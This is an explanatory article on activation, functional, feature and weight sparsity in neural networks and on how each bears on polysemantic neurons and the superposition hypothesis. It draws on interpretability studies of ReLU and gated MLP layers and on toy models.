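# Whether large language models develop sparser internal representations, and what that means for polysemantic neurons

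## Neurons, features and the meanings of sparsity

Large language models are neural networks that predict text. Much of their computation passes through small units called neurons, and even a modest model has hundreds of thousands of them. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out how such networks compute what they compute, have long asked whether a person can understand a model by studying its neurons one at a time. The answer depends partly on sparsity, the extent to which a model uses only a few of its parts at once, and polysemanticity, the tendency of a single neuron to respond to several unrelated things. Whether a sparser model has neurons with clearer meanings depends on what is sparse, and researchers use the word for at least four different quantities.

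Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) write in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that early studies of single neurons followed the "neuron doctrine" of neuroscience, which holds that the individual neuron is the basic unit of the nervous system. Researchers then found neurons in both artificial networks and brains that respond to several kinds of thing, and much of the field moved to other units of analysis. In late 2026, researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire and in a fellowship program at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, argued for returning to individual neurons.

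### What an MLP neuron does

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Each token gets a vector, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers, that passes through a stack of blocks. Each block computes something from the vector and adds the result back. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. In a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, each block has two parts. The attention part carries information from one token to another. The MLP layer (multilayer perceptron, also called a feedforward network or FFN) works on each token separately and contains the neurons.

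The original transformer's MLP layer had two matrices with a nonlinear function between them. Leaving out constant offsets, its formula is

`MLP(x) = W_out ReLU(W_in x)`

where `x` is the vector that the layer reads from the residual stream and `ReLU(z)` is `z` when `z` is positive and zero otherwise. Each neuron owns one row of `W_in` and one column of `W_out`. It first takes a weighted sum of the numbers in `x`, with its row as the weights, so the sum is large when `x` points in roughly the same direction as the row. ReLU then passes a positive sum through and replaces a negative one with zero. The result is a single number, the neuron's activation. Finally the layer multiplies the neuron's column by that activation and adds the product to the residual stream. A neuron of this kind can be exactly off, and it can never go negative.

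Most current models use a gated form, which Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, give as

`MLP(x) = W_d((W_u x) * s(W_g x))`

The asterisk means entry-by-entry multiplication. Each neuron now has two input rows, one in the "up" matrix `W_u` and one in the "gate" matrix `W_g`, and one output column in the "down" matrix `W_d`. The function `s` is usually SiLU or GELU, which are smooth relatives of ReLU. `SiLU(z)` equals `z / (1 + e^-z)`, which is close to `z` for large positive inputs and close to zero for large negative ones. In between, it dips below zero, to a minimum of about −0.28.

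Suppose a neuron's gate sum is 3 and its up sum is 2. SiLU turns the 3 into about 2.86, so the activation is about 5.7. If the up sum is −2 instead, the activation is about −5.7. The up sum can have either sign, so an open gate can produce activations of either sign. If the gate sum is −4, SiLU returns about −0.07, and an up sum of 2 gives an activation of about −0.14. The gate is practically closed, but the activation is still not zero. It would be exactly zero only if one of the two factors were, which almost never happens because each sum adds thousands of products. Anyone who counts inactive neurons in a gated model must therefore choose a cut-off for "near zero", which ReLU models did not require.

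The writing step is the same in both designs. A neuron adds its activation times one fixed vector to the residual stream (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*). The activation changes from token to token but the vector does not, so a neuron can only push the residual stream forward or backward along a single line. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gives an example from the open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One neuron in layer 28 promotes the word "John" both in a passage about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in one about the author of the fourth Gospel. With its gate open, this neuron has only negative activations, so in practice it adds its output vector in reverse. Because positive and negative activations push in opposite directions, they can have separate functions, and some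 researchers treat each sign as its own unit, called a neuron pole.

### Neurons with several meanings

The best-known neuron with several meanings is in InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) reported that it responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. (Neurons in that network take input from patches of an image, but each applies ReLU to a weighted sum, as the older MLP neuron does.) Images optimized to excite the neuron contained eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, which was evidence against its responding to some subtle visual property that cats and cars share. Olah and colleagues called such neurons polysemantic; a neuron with one meaning is monosemantic. Cammarata now attributes the early examples to ordinary and mostly fixable defects of the networks and tools of the time.

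Polysemantic neurons make a model's weights hard to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections. Nobody can examine those connections separately by looking at the weight, so spending more time reading the model neuron by neuron doesn't solve the problem.

How many neurons are polysemantic depends in part on how one counts meanings. InceptionV1 also has a neuron for dog heads that fires whether the dog faces left or right. The two views look quite different as patterns of pixels, but few people would call them unrelated. Other cases are less obvious. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) notes that whether a neuron is called polysemantic can depend on what one accepts as a single concept, and that responses may look unrelated until one understands the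 computation they support. For example, the texts that activate the "John" neuron mix computer security with scripture, but the neuron has a single effect on the output. An automated description of its activating texts, of the kind that much earlier research relied on, did not mention the name. Any figure for the share of polysemantic neurons therefore depends on whether one looks at inputs or outputs, and on what one means by "unrelated".

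Researchers call a concept inside a model a feature, and usually describe it as a property of the input that the model represents as a direction in the space of activations. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) write the activation vector as a sum, `x_1 W_1 + x_2 W_2 + ...`, where each `W_i` is the direction of one feature and each `x_i` is how strongly that feature is present. Word embeddings, the vectors that represent single words, provide a familiar example. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a vector close to "queen", as if gender were a direction that could be added or removed. This picture is well supported as a rough description, but it has no agreed foundation. Elhage and colleagues considered three working definitions of a feature and did not commit to any, though they wrote with one in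 mind, which was roughly that a feature is something to which a sufficiently large network would devote a neuron. Three years later, Sharkey and colleagues still found it hard to define a feature formally in a satisfying way.

A neuron is also a direction, the one along which only that neuron's activation changes. Whether features should line up with neuron directions depends on the architecture. An MLP layer applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately, which distinguishes the neuron directions from all others and makes features somewhat more likely to align with them. Elhage and colleagues call such a set of directions a privileged basis. The residual stream has no privileged basis in principle, because one could transform all its coordinates, undo the transformation in the weights that read from it, and have an identical model with entirely different axes. Asking what a single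 residual stream coordinate means therefore makes much less sense than asking what a neuron means.

### Superposition

The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons has been the superposition hypothesis, which Elhage and colleagues developed at Anthropic. According to this hypothesis, a network represents more features than it has dimensions by using feature directions that overlap slightly.

The arithmetic is short. Suppose two features have directions `W_1` and `W_2`, each of length one. To find out how strongly feature 1 is present, one takes the dot product of the activation vector with `W_1`, which gives

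`x_1 + x_2 (W_1 · W_2)`

If the directions are perpendicular, the second term vanishes and the reading is exact. A space of *n* dimensions can hold at most *n* mutually perpendicular directions, so storing more than *n* features forces some to overlap. The number of nearly perpendicular directions, however, can grow exponentially with *n*. If the overlap `W_1 · W_2` is 0.1, feature 2 at full strength adds 0.1 to the reading of feature 1, so feature 1 appears to be present at a tenth of full strength even when it is absent. This error is called interference. A nonlinear function with a threshold can discard a false reading of 0.1, but if twenty such features are present at once and their overlaps have the same sign, the false readings add up to 2, twice the size of a genuine signal. Overlapping storage is therefore useful only if few features are present at once, a condition that Elhage and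 colleagues varied directly in small artificial networks.

Superposition and polysemanticity are easy to confuse. Polysemanticity is observed in a particular neuron, while superposition is a hypothesis about how a whole layer or vector stores its features. The essay *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* quotes a glossary by the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, in which he writes that superposition in neurons implies polysemanticity, because there are more features than neurons, but that polysemanticity does not imply superposition.

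Neurons can be polysemantic even when a layer represents no more features than it has neurons. Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents two unrelated features. One feature raises both activations by equal amounts, and the other raises the first and lowers the second by equal amounts. Each neuron responds to both features, so both neurons are polysemantic. But the two feature directions are perpendicular, so adding the activations isolates the first feature and subtracting them isolates the second, without interference. A researcher could separate the features by rotating the coordinates to align with them, which is much easier than separating a thousand features that share a hundred neurons.

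Superposition can also occur in word embeddings and the residual stream, which have no neurons in the strict sense but may still hold more features than they have dimensions. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, holds that typical transformers near their full capacity have something like superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is greater, but none in the MLP neurons, because interference everywhere would create too much noise. Whether or not that is right, evidence of superposition in the residual stream does not by itself show that neurons are polysemantic.

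### Four kinds of sparsity

| Kind | What it measures | Example of a high value |
|---|---|---|
| Activation sparsity | The share of neurons that are zero or near zero on a given token | 95 of 100 neurons fall below the cut-off |
| Functional sparsity | The share of neurons that one can switch off on each token while performance stays within a set limit | Switching off 90 of 100 neurons barely changes the predictions |
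| Feature sparsity | How rarely a feature occurs in the data, and so how few features are present at once | A chess opening comes up once in a million tokens |
| Weight sparsity | The share of a network's connections that are exactly zero | 99 of 100 entries in the matrices are zero |

Activation sparsity is the oldest and most literal sense of the term. *Sparse Representations in Artificial and Biological Neural Networks* (Bricken, 2025) defines sparsity in this sense, as only a small fraction of neurons being active at any time, in both brains and machines. In a ReLU network, counting zero activations measures it. In a gated network, the count depends on the cut-off below which a neuron is considered inactive, and a neuron with a small activation can still matter if its output vector is long.

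Functional sparsity avoids the cut-off by measuring what share of its activations a model can do without. Szatkowski and colleagues rank the entries of an activation vector by size, ignoring their signs, and keep the largest until their sizes add up to a chosen fraction *p* of the total. For example, the sizes of the activations 6, −3, 0.5, −0.3 and 0.2 sum to 10. With *p* at 0.9, the rule keeps the 6 and the −3 and sets the other three to zero, for a sparsity of 60 percent. The researchers apply the rule in every layer at many values of *p*, test the model on standard tasks each time, and report the highest sparsity at which it keeps at least 99 percent of its original performance.

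Other researchers set the limit differently, so their percentages are not directly comparable. Tigges and colleagues studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLP blocks. Switching off the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations on each pass raised the loss, the standard measure of error in predicting text, by 2.9 percent. The 92.2 percent covers only neurons in the blocks that the router chose. Counting the idle blocks as well would have made the same model look sparser.

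Feature sparsity describes how rarely the things a model represents appear in its input, and is not a property of the model's neurons. Elhage and colleagues define the sparsity `S_i` of feature `i` as the probability that the feature is zero on a given input. Most features of text are presumably very sparse, because few passages concern any particular person, chemical or line of poetry.

Features can be rare even when the neurons that represent them are often active. *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) uses an example from neuroscience in which a handful of neurons must represent shapes of different colors. One scheme gives every colored shape its own neuron, so a red circle activates only that neuron. Another uses four neurons and gives each colored shape its own pattern of on and off, as four binary digits can encode sixteen numbers. The colored shapes are equally rare under both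 schemes, but in the four-neuron code several neurons are often on together, sometimes all four, and no neuron has a meaning on its own. The code works only because one shape appears at a time. If features are dense, so that combinations are common, a network can represent only one per neuron. Neurons can therefore be shared only when features are sparse, but a reader who takes "sparse" to mean "few active neurons" will conclude that sparsity works against sharing.

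Weight sparsity is a property of the network's fixed parameters, so it is the same for every token. It rarely arises by accident. Sharkey and colleagues list the usual ways to obtain it, including pruning, which removes connections and may be followed by further training, and penalizing the number of nonzero weights during training. Fewer connections leave less to trace between neurons, but they do not determine whether each connected neuron has a single meaning.

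*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses "sparse" to mean that a circuit, the set of units that carries out a particular task, needs few MLP neurons. Many other neurons can still be active on the same token for other reasons. A sparse autoencoder, which is a second network, is sparse because its designers trained it to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary.

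### Two equally sparse neurons

We can learn little about what a neuron represents from how often it fires. In a hypothetical text of a million tokens, two neurons might each fire on 10,000 tokens, or 1 percent. Neuron A fires on every token that comes from a recipe and on no others. Neuron B fires on every token from ten unrelated subjects, including weather reports, tax law and chess commentary, which each make up 0.1 percent of the text.

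Neurons A and B are equally sparse in their activity, since both are silent on 99 percent of tokens. A layer made only of neurons like A would have, on average, 1 percent of its neurons active per token, and so would a layer made only of neurons like B, because each neuron is active on 1 percent of tokens. Functional sparsity doesn't distinguish them either, because switching off either neuron on the tokens where it is silent changes nothing.

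A is much easier to interpret than B, because it fires only when the subject is recipes. When B fires, ten subjects are equally likely, which leaves log2(10), or about 3.3 bits, of uncertainty. B also adds the same output vector whichever subject activated it, so later layers can distinguish the subjects only by using information from other neurons.

A and B differ in feature sparsity. Each of B's subjects is ten times rarer than A's, so they can share a neuron and rarely collide. If the ten subjects occur independently, each of the 45 possible pairs coincides on about one token in a million, so B has to represent two subjects at once on roughly 45 of the 10,000 tokens on which it fires. If the subjects were rarer still, there would be fewer collisions, or B could represent more subjects at the same firing rate. A monosemantic neuron also need not fire rarely. A neuron that fired on every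 English token, in a model that processes mostly English, would be active nearly all the time and still be monosemantic. Telling A from B therefore requires looking at which tokens make the neuron fire, or at what its output does.

### Three positions

Some researchers hold that ordinary training already produces sparse activity. This claim concerns activation and functional sparsity and leaves open what the active neurons represent. The superposition account assumes that features are sparse and predicts that rare, unrelated features will share neurons. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, estimates that about 90 percent of neuron poles in one open language model have one main function, and regards most of the apparent mixtures as related meanings that developed from one another. Researchers disagree about whether the features that share a neuron are arbitrary or related, whether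 superposition occurs in MLP neurons at all, and whether the sparsity found with learned dictionaries comes from the model or from the dictionary method. They also disagree about what happens as models get larger. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) found that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons on each token but a larger number of them, which can be read as either more sparsity or less.

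## The view that training makes networks sparse

The claim that ordinary training produces sparse activations rests mainly on measurements of ReLU networks, where inactive neurons are easy to count. *Compressing DMA Engine* (2017) reported that the share of active neurons in AlexNet, an early image classifier, dropped sharply as training began and later partly recovered. In *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*, Li, You and colleagues (2023) found a much stronger effect in transformers and tried to find its cause.

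### Sparse activity in trained transformers

Most of their language experiments used T5-Base, a 220-million-parameter model with 12 encoder layers and 12 decoder layers. Each MLP layer has 3,072 ReLU neurons. The researchers trained the model to fill in missing stretches of web text and counted nonzero activations during training. At the start, about 50 percent were nonzero, because random weights produce positive and negative sums equally often and ReLU sets the negative ones to zero. By the end of training, the average across layers was 2.7 percent, with 1.1 percent in the sparsest layer and 12.0 percent in the densest. An average layer therefore had about 83 of its 3,072 neurons active on each token, although nothing in the training objective encouraged sparsity. Most of the drop came early in training, and the percentage then stayed fairly stable.

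Other transformers were similarly sparse after training. ViT, an image classifier, ended with 6.3 percent of activations nonzero, and BERT, an older language model, with less than 10 percent. T5 was as sparse on text held back from training as on the training text. ResNets, which are convolutional image classifiers, were denser, with more than 10 percent of activations nonzero in every layer. A version of BERT with the tanh function, which turns negative inputs into negative outputs instead of zeros, did not become sparse. Training alone is therefore not enough to make a network sparse, because the activation function must also allow neurons to be off.

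A low average could also arise if a few neurons fired on every token and the rest were "dead" (never fired). To check this, Li and colleagues ran a pretrained T5-Base on 800 passages, or about 410,000 tokens. In the first encoder layer, a few neurons fired on around half of the tokens, but about 93.5 percent of neurons fired on less than 10 percent of them. None was dead, though the least active neuron fired on only about 0.001 percent of tokens, or roughly four. The other layers looked similar, so the model uses nearly all of its neurons, but different tokens activate different small sets.

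### Larger models

The same researchers varied the depth and width of T5 separately. Deeper models were sparser. In a 32-layer version, many of the middle layers had less than 1 percent of activations nonzero, a level that no layer of the shallower models reached. Widening the MLP layers alone lowered the percentage of active neurons but raised their number. Suppose a layer grows from 3,000 neurons to 6,000 while the active share falls from 3 percent to 2 percent. It now uses 120 neurons on each token instead of 90, so anyone tracing what the model did on that token has more neurons to examine.

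Size may matter less than these results suggest. In *Sparsing Law*, Luo, Song and colleagues (2024) trained gated models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters and measured functional sparsity by switching off the weakest neurons until perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose by 1 percent. They fitted a curve to the share of neurons active in each model during training to estimate the limit that share would approach with unlimited data. Among models of similar proportions, the limit hardly changed with size, rising by 1.7 percentage points from the smallest model to the largest with ReLU and falling by 2.7 points with SiLU. Deeper, narrower models were sparser up to a point, in line with the T5 result. The two studies are probably compatible, since Li and colleagues increased one dimension of the model at a time, while Luo and colleagues increased them all in proportion.

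### Tests of three possible causes

Li and colleagues considered three explanations that have nothing to do with how training proceeds, and designed an experiment to challenge each one. All three experiments used ViT and ImageNet-21k, a collection of 14 million labeled photographs.

One explanation for sparsity is that labels organize the data. If every picture of a beagle has the label "beagle", a network can represent the picture compactly, perhaps with few neurons. The researchers tested this by replacing 50, 70 or 100 percent of the labels with random ones. If meaningful labels cause sparsity, this should make activity dense. Instead, activity became sparser as the proportion of random labels rose to 70 percent. With all labels random, the early layers became sparser still and the later ones denser, but activity stayed below 10 percent in every layer, so meaningful labels are not necessary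 for sparsity. *Regularization by Misclassification in ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) had already found that label noise produces sparse activity by itself, in experiments ranging from a single neuron to a small ResNet.

The researchers also tested whether sparsity comes instead from regularities in the photographs, such as edges and recurring objects, which a network could use to describe each image with few active neurons. They replaced every photograph with random pixels, which have no such regularities. The first four layers became sparser and the last few denser, and again no layer reached 10 percent.

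The remaining explanation was that the network had spare capacity. A large network can memorize even random images with random labels, and it may need only a few neurons for each one. To rule this out, the researchers generated new random images and labels throughout training and never repeated a pair, so the network could neither find a pattern nor memorize the answers. Activity in the middle layers rose to between 10 and 20 percent, the largest change in any of the experiments, but was still far below the 50 percent of an untrained network.

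All three changes to the data affected how sparse each layer became, but activity still fell well below its starting level every time, even when there was nothing to learn. Li and colleagues tentatively concluded, by elimination, that sparsity comes from the training process itself. They did not repeat the tests on a language model.

### How training turns neurons off

Their theoretical argument is simple for squared error, which is half the squared distance between the network's output and a target `y`. Let the output be the sum of `a_i v_i`, where `a_i` is the activation of neuron `i` in the last hidden layer and `v_i` is its output vector. The slope of the error with respect to the activation of an active neuron `k` is

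`a_k |v_k|^2 + (sum over other neurons i of a_i v_i · v_k) − v_k · y`

Before training, the output vectors are random, independent of each other and of the target, and zero on average. The second and third terms therefore average to zero. The first term is positive whenever the neuron is active, so on average the error increases with the neuron's activation. Gradient descent changes the weights to reduce the error, so it lowers the activation.

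An untrained neuron adds a random vector to the output, so reducing that randomness reduces the error. The effect occurs with any target that is independent of the random weights, which is why it persists with random labels. ReLU also makes the change hard to reverse, because once a neuron's sum is negative on some token, the slope there is zero and that token can no longer push the neuron back up. Li and colleagues proved the same result for cross-entropy, the error measure that language models use. Both proofs cover only the last layer and the first training step, because after one update the weights are no longer independent of the targets.

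*Bug or Feature²* (Shvetsov, Serkov and colleagues, 2026) extended the proof to every layer and examined the effect in the weights. The activations that a ReLU layer passes on are never negative, so training can lower the next layer's sums by making its weights more negative. The researchers observed this drift in the first training steps, even in a five-layer network trained on random numbers. The first layer, whose inputs had not passed through a ReLU, did not drift, as the theory predicts. In GPT-nano, a language model with 124 million parameters, 89 percent of the sums entering the ReLU neurons were negative by the end of training. This inactivity apparently did no harm, since the model's loss stayed nearly flat up to about 91 percent inactivity.

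The drift may not be the whole explanation. Shvetsov and colleagues argue that normalization suppresses the drift when it subtracts the average from a layer's values. In their ResNet, which normalizes this way just before each ReLU, only 43.6 percent of the sums were below zero. But adding layer normalization, which also subtracts an average, to a plain network barely changed the figure (68.6 percent against 70.8). When Li and colleagues removed the normalization from a ResNet, most layers kept about the same level of activity, although the researchers had to lower the learning rate to train it at all. The proof also applies only at the start of training.

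### Later training and flat minima

For the rest of training, most theories explain sparsity by flatness. A minimum is flat if small changes to the weights barely raise the loss. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the weights using small random batches of data, tends to settle in flat regions because the noise in its updates pushes the weights out of narrow ones. An inactive ReLU neuron contributes to flatness because a small change to its input weights leaves its output at zero and so doesn't affect the loss.

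Andriushchenko, Bahri and colleagues (2023), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Leads to Low-Rank Features*, studied a training method that deliberately seeks flat regions of the loss. In a two-layer ReLU network, the method set many activations to zero, though its effects in deep networks were more complicated. Ordinary SGD can have a similar effect if its steps are large. Andriushchenko, Varre and colleagues (2022), in *SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features*, trained DenseNets, another family of image classifiers, with different step sizes. Near the output, 50 to 60 percent of activations were typically nonzero after training with small steps, compared with 10 to 20 percent with large ones. Their measure, which they call feature sparsity, is a form of activation sparsity that counts neurons with nearly identical activity as one. The supporting theory covers only a very simple kind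 of linear network, and they conjecture that it extends to deep networks.

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2023), in *A Theoretical Explanation of Activation Sparsity through Flat Minima and Adversarial Robustness*, proposed an argument for deep networks under ordinary training. A flat minimum makes a network robust to small disturbances of its internal values, and one way to be robust is to have few neurons through which a disturbance can pass. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards the Connection between Activation Sparsity and Flat Minima*, turned this into an equation, which for a ReLU layer that processes one token reads

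`average number of active neurons = G / g`

Here `G` is the average squared size of the gradient for the layer's input weights, and `g` is the average amount that one active neuron contributes to it. Inactive neurons contribute nothing, so dividing `G` by `g` gives the number of active neurons. The main step is a proof that `G` equals a measure of flatness, with smaller values meaning flatter.

The equation holds throughout training, whether the network is sparse or dense, so it cannot by itself explain why activity falls. To find the cause, the researchers measured both quantities in a ViT. Both rose during training, but `g` rose faster, so the number of active neurons fell. By this measure, the network moved to less flat regions as it became sparser, which is hard to reconcile with the simple explanation that networks become sparse because training moves them toward flatter regions. Late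 in training on ImageNet, activity became somewhat denser again.

A ReLU neuron outputs zero over the same range of inputs where small changes to the input have no effect. In another experiment, the researchers separated these two properties by designing activation functions with a flat stretch at a nonzero output. After training a ViT with these functions, they found that in most layers at least 70 percent of neurons were on the flat stretch, and so had nonzero activations. The zeros in ReLU networks may therefore be a by-product of training that favors insensitivity to small input changes.

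### Whether sparse activity implies single meanings

Some researchers treat sparse activity as a sign of specialization. Luo and colleagues propose using the share of active neurons to track how far neurons have specialized during training, and Li and colleagues suggested that their finding might help researchers build more interpretable networks. The reasoning is that a neuron that fires on few tokens is selective, and a selective neuron probably responds to one subject.

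The experiments with random data undermine this reasoning. Random pixels contain no objects to detect, yet the neurons of a ViT trained on them were about as inactive as those of a ViT trained on photographs. Li and colleagues found a more extreme case in two-layer networks trained on an endless supply of random images and labels. Their accuracy was 10 percent, no better than chance, and almost none of their neurons were active. Judged by activity alone, these networks would seem the most specialized, although they had learned nothing. If neurons become inactive whether or not there are concepts to represent, their inactivity in a language model is not evidence that each of them represents one concept.

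This objection shows that the inference is invalid, but the conclusion may well be true. The random-data experiments cannot rule out that neurons in a model trained on real text have single meanings.

The firing rates in T5 do not strongly suggest that neurons have narrow meanings either. In the first encoder layer, 99 percent of neurons fired on more than 1 percent of tokens, and more than nine in ten fired on between 1 and 10 percent, about as often as the most common English words occur. If such a neuron has only one meaning, that meaning must be frequent, such as a grammatical category or a broad topic, but the neuron could equally have dozens of rare meanings. The number of active neurons does not resolve this, because the 83 that fire on an average token could represent 83 separate concepts or a single concept spread over all of them.

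The pressure toward sparse activity can even keep unrelated features in the same neuron. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes work by Lecomte and colleagues on networks with at least as many neurons as features, so every feature could have its own neuron. At random initialization, several features may be closest to the same neuron. According to the summary in *Spectral Superposition* (2026), training then reinforces the overlap, and both regularization and noise in the neurons can contribute.

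A simplified calculation indicates how common such accidents could be. If 100 features each settle on one of 100 neurons at random, about 37 neurons get no feature, 37 get exactly one and 26 get two or more. Those 26 are polysemantic, even though each feature activates only one neuron and activity is therefore as sparse as it can be. Lecomte and colleagues established the mechanism in stylized settings and also observed it in trained models, but it is unknown how much of the polysemanticity in language models it explains. Elhage and colleagues found a different effect in their small networks, where neurons became polysemantic as the features became rarer.

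### From ReLU to current models

T5 and ViT had ReLU neurons in these experiments. ViT normally uses GELU, but Li and colleagues replaced it with ReLU so that they could count zeros, and the change lowered accuracy by 0.2 percentage points. Most current language models use gated layers with SiLU or GELU, where exact zeros are rare.

Part of the mechanism carries over to smooth functions. In a small image classifier with GELU, Shvetsov and colleagues found that 63 percent of the sums entering the neurons were negative, although only 2.6 percent of the activations were exactly zero. When they replaced GELU with ReLU and trained for one more pass through the data, the share of exact zeros rose to 70 percent and accuracy did not fall. The neurons had already been close to off, and ReLU only turned their small outputs into exact zeros. But neither that network nor GPT-nano had gates, and the proofs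 do not cover gated layers.

Luo and colleagues trained gated models with ReLU and SiLU activation functions. As the models were trained on more text, the share of neurons they needed fell toward a limit in the ReLU models but rose in the SiLU models. The SiLU models were also less sparse than ReLU models of the same size, with comparable performance on standard tasks. Longer training therefore reduced functional sparsity in the design closest to that of current models, so the sparsity of the largest models has to be measured directly and cannot be inferred from T5.

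## The view that rare features share neurons

Because firing rates reveal little about what a neuron represents, supporters of the superposition account start from the features. They use "sparse" to refer to feature sparsity, meaning that most of the features a language model represents are rare. Unrelated features can therefore share a neuron and seldom collide. Elhage and colleagues give themselves as an example, since language models contain information about several of them even though their names presumably appear less than once in a million tokens. A neuron dedicated to one of them would be inactive almost all the time.

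Nobody has a complete list of the features in a language model, so this view is hard to test directly. Elhage and colleagues instead trained very small networks on artificial data. Because they chose the features themselves, they could check how the networks stored each one.

### A network with a bottleneck

The input `x` is a list of *n* numbers, and each number is one feature. A feature is zero with probability *S* and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1, so it is present with probability *p* = 1 − *S*. The network compresses the *n* numbers into a smaller number *m* and then tries to reconstruct them:

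`h = W x`

`x' = ReLU(W^T h + b) = ReLU(W^T W x + b)`

Column `W_i` of the matrix `W` is the direction in which the network stores feature `i`. To read the feature back, the network takes the dot product of `h` with the same direction, adds a constant `b_i` (the bias) and applies ReLU. A negative bias is useful because it cancels small false readings caused by interference. Training minimizes the loss

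`L = sum over inputs and features of I_i (x_i − x'_i)^2`

where `I_i` is the importance of feature `i`. Importance stands in for the fact that some features of text help a model's predictions more than others.

One of these networks had 20 features of decreasing importance and 5 dimensions. When every feature was always present, the network represented the five most important ones in perpendicular directions and did not represent the other 15. As the researchers made the features rarer, it represented more than five, in overlapping directions. The less important features began to overlap first and the most important ones last. A version without the ReLU represented only the top five, however rare the features were. Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI, among others, reproduced the basic results.

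### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case has two equally important features and one dimension, so `h` is a single number. Each feature is present with probability *p*, independently of the other. The network can drop one feature or store both in the same dimension.

To drop the second feature, the network uses the weights `W = [1, 0]`. It reproduces the first feature exactly and always guesses the average value of the second, which is *p*/2. The expected squared error is then the variance of the second feature:

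`cost of dropping = p/3 − p^2/4`

To store both, it uses `W = [1, −1]`, so that `h = x_1 − x_2`. With no bias, the two estimates are `ReLU(h)` and `ReLU(−h)`. If only the first feature is present, with a value of 0.6, then `h` is 0.6 and the estimates are 0.6 and 0, which is exactly right. If only the second is present, `h` is −0.6 and the estimates are 0 and 0.6, again exactly right. Errors occur only when both are present. With values of 0.6 and 0.2, for example, `h` is 0.4 and the estimates are 0.4 and 0, so each is off by 0.2, the smaller of the two values. The square of the smaller of two random values between 0 and 1 averages 1/6. Two such errors add up to 1/3, and both features are present with probability *p*², which gives

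`cost of sharing = p^2/3`

| Probability *p* that a feature is present | Cost of sharing | Cost of dropping one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.213 | 0.107 |
| 4/7 (about 0.57) | 0.109 | 0.109 |
| 0.05 | 0.0008 | 0.016 |
| 0.001 | 0.0000003 | 0.0003 |

Sharing a neuron causes less error than dropping a feature whenever *p* is below 4/7. At 0.05 it causes about a nineteenth as much, and at 0.001 about a thousandth. The gap widens as *p* falls because dropping a feature causes an error every time that feature appears, while sharing causes one only when both features appear at once.

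This result depends on the ReLU. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* works through a similar example and shows that the best linear reading of `h` leaves half of each feature's variance unexplained, however rare the features are. The two halves add up to the full variance of one feature, the same amount left unexplained by dropping one feature and keeping the other. Sharing a neuron therefore has no benefit without a nonlinear function.

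Importance also matters, because sharing a dimension exposes the more important feature to errors. If errors in the second feature count only a tenth as much as errors in the first, then by the same calculation, sharing is better only when *p* is below 0.16. This fits the 20-feature network, where the most important features were the last to share.

### Sharp transitions and geometric arrangements

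Elhage and colleagues trained networks on the two-feature problem while varying *p* and the importance of the second feature. The networks either ignored that feature, stored it together with the first, or gave it the whole dimension, and small changes in the data could switch them from one solution to another. The researchers call this switch a phase change. It happens because the loss of one solution falls below that of a quite different one, so the best weights jump from `[1, 0]` to `[1, −1]` without passing through the values between.

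In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the two-feature problem exactly for a network without biases and found that in some regions the best weights change smoothly rather than abruptly. When both features are common and important, the best solution gives them nearly equal weights of about 0.71 with the same sign, so the network stores something like their sum. The threshold of 4/7 is therefore the point where two particular solutions have the same loss, and other solutions may have a lower one.

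In larger networks, the features formed regular shapes. To describe them, Elhage and colleagues measured what fraction of a dimension each feature has to itself:

`D_i = |W_i|^2 / (sum over all features j of (U_i · W_j)^2)`

Here `U_i` is `W_i` scaled to length one. A feature that overlaps with no other has a value of 1. Two features in opposite directions each have a value of 1/(1 + 1), or one half. Three features can share a plane at angles of 120 degrees. Each pair then has an overlap of −1/2, so each feature has a value of 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4), or two thirds. When only one of the three is present, its false readings on the other two are negative and ReLU removes them. Five features can form a pentagon in the same plane, with two fifths of a dimension each, but neighbors then have positive overlaps of about 0.31, and the network needs a negative bias to suppress the resulting false readings.

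In networks with 400 features and 30 dimensions, the values clustered at these fractions and at those for tetrahedra and one other solid. Elhage and colleagues doubt that such tidy geometry occurs in real models. They think superposition and the mixture of monosemantic and polysemantic neurons are more likely to occur there.

Which features share neurons probably matters more for language models than the shapes the features form. When the researchers made some features occur together, the networks tended to give them perpendicular directions, and when features excluded one another, the networks tended to give them opposite directions. A chess opening and a cooking term, which rarely appear together, should therefore share a neuron more readily than two chess terms. But when space was short, features that occurred together ended up close to each other, and when it was shorter still, the network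 merged them into one. Superposition therefore explains unrelated meanings in the same neuron more easily than related ones, but related meanings do not rule it out.

### Why rarer features mean more sharing

If "sparser" means that features are rarer, the superposition account predicts that a model with sparser representations will be harder to interpret. As features become rarer, sharing neurons causes less interference between them, so the network can store more features in the same space and each neuron is likely to have more meanings.

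Olah's explanation for the extra room is that if most combinations of features never occur, the patterns of activity that would have represented them can represent other features.

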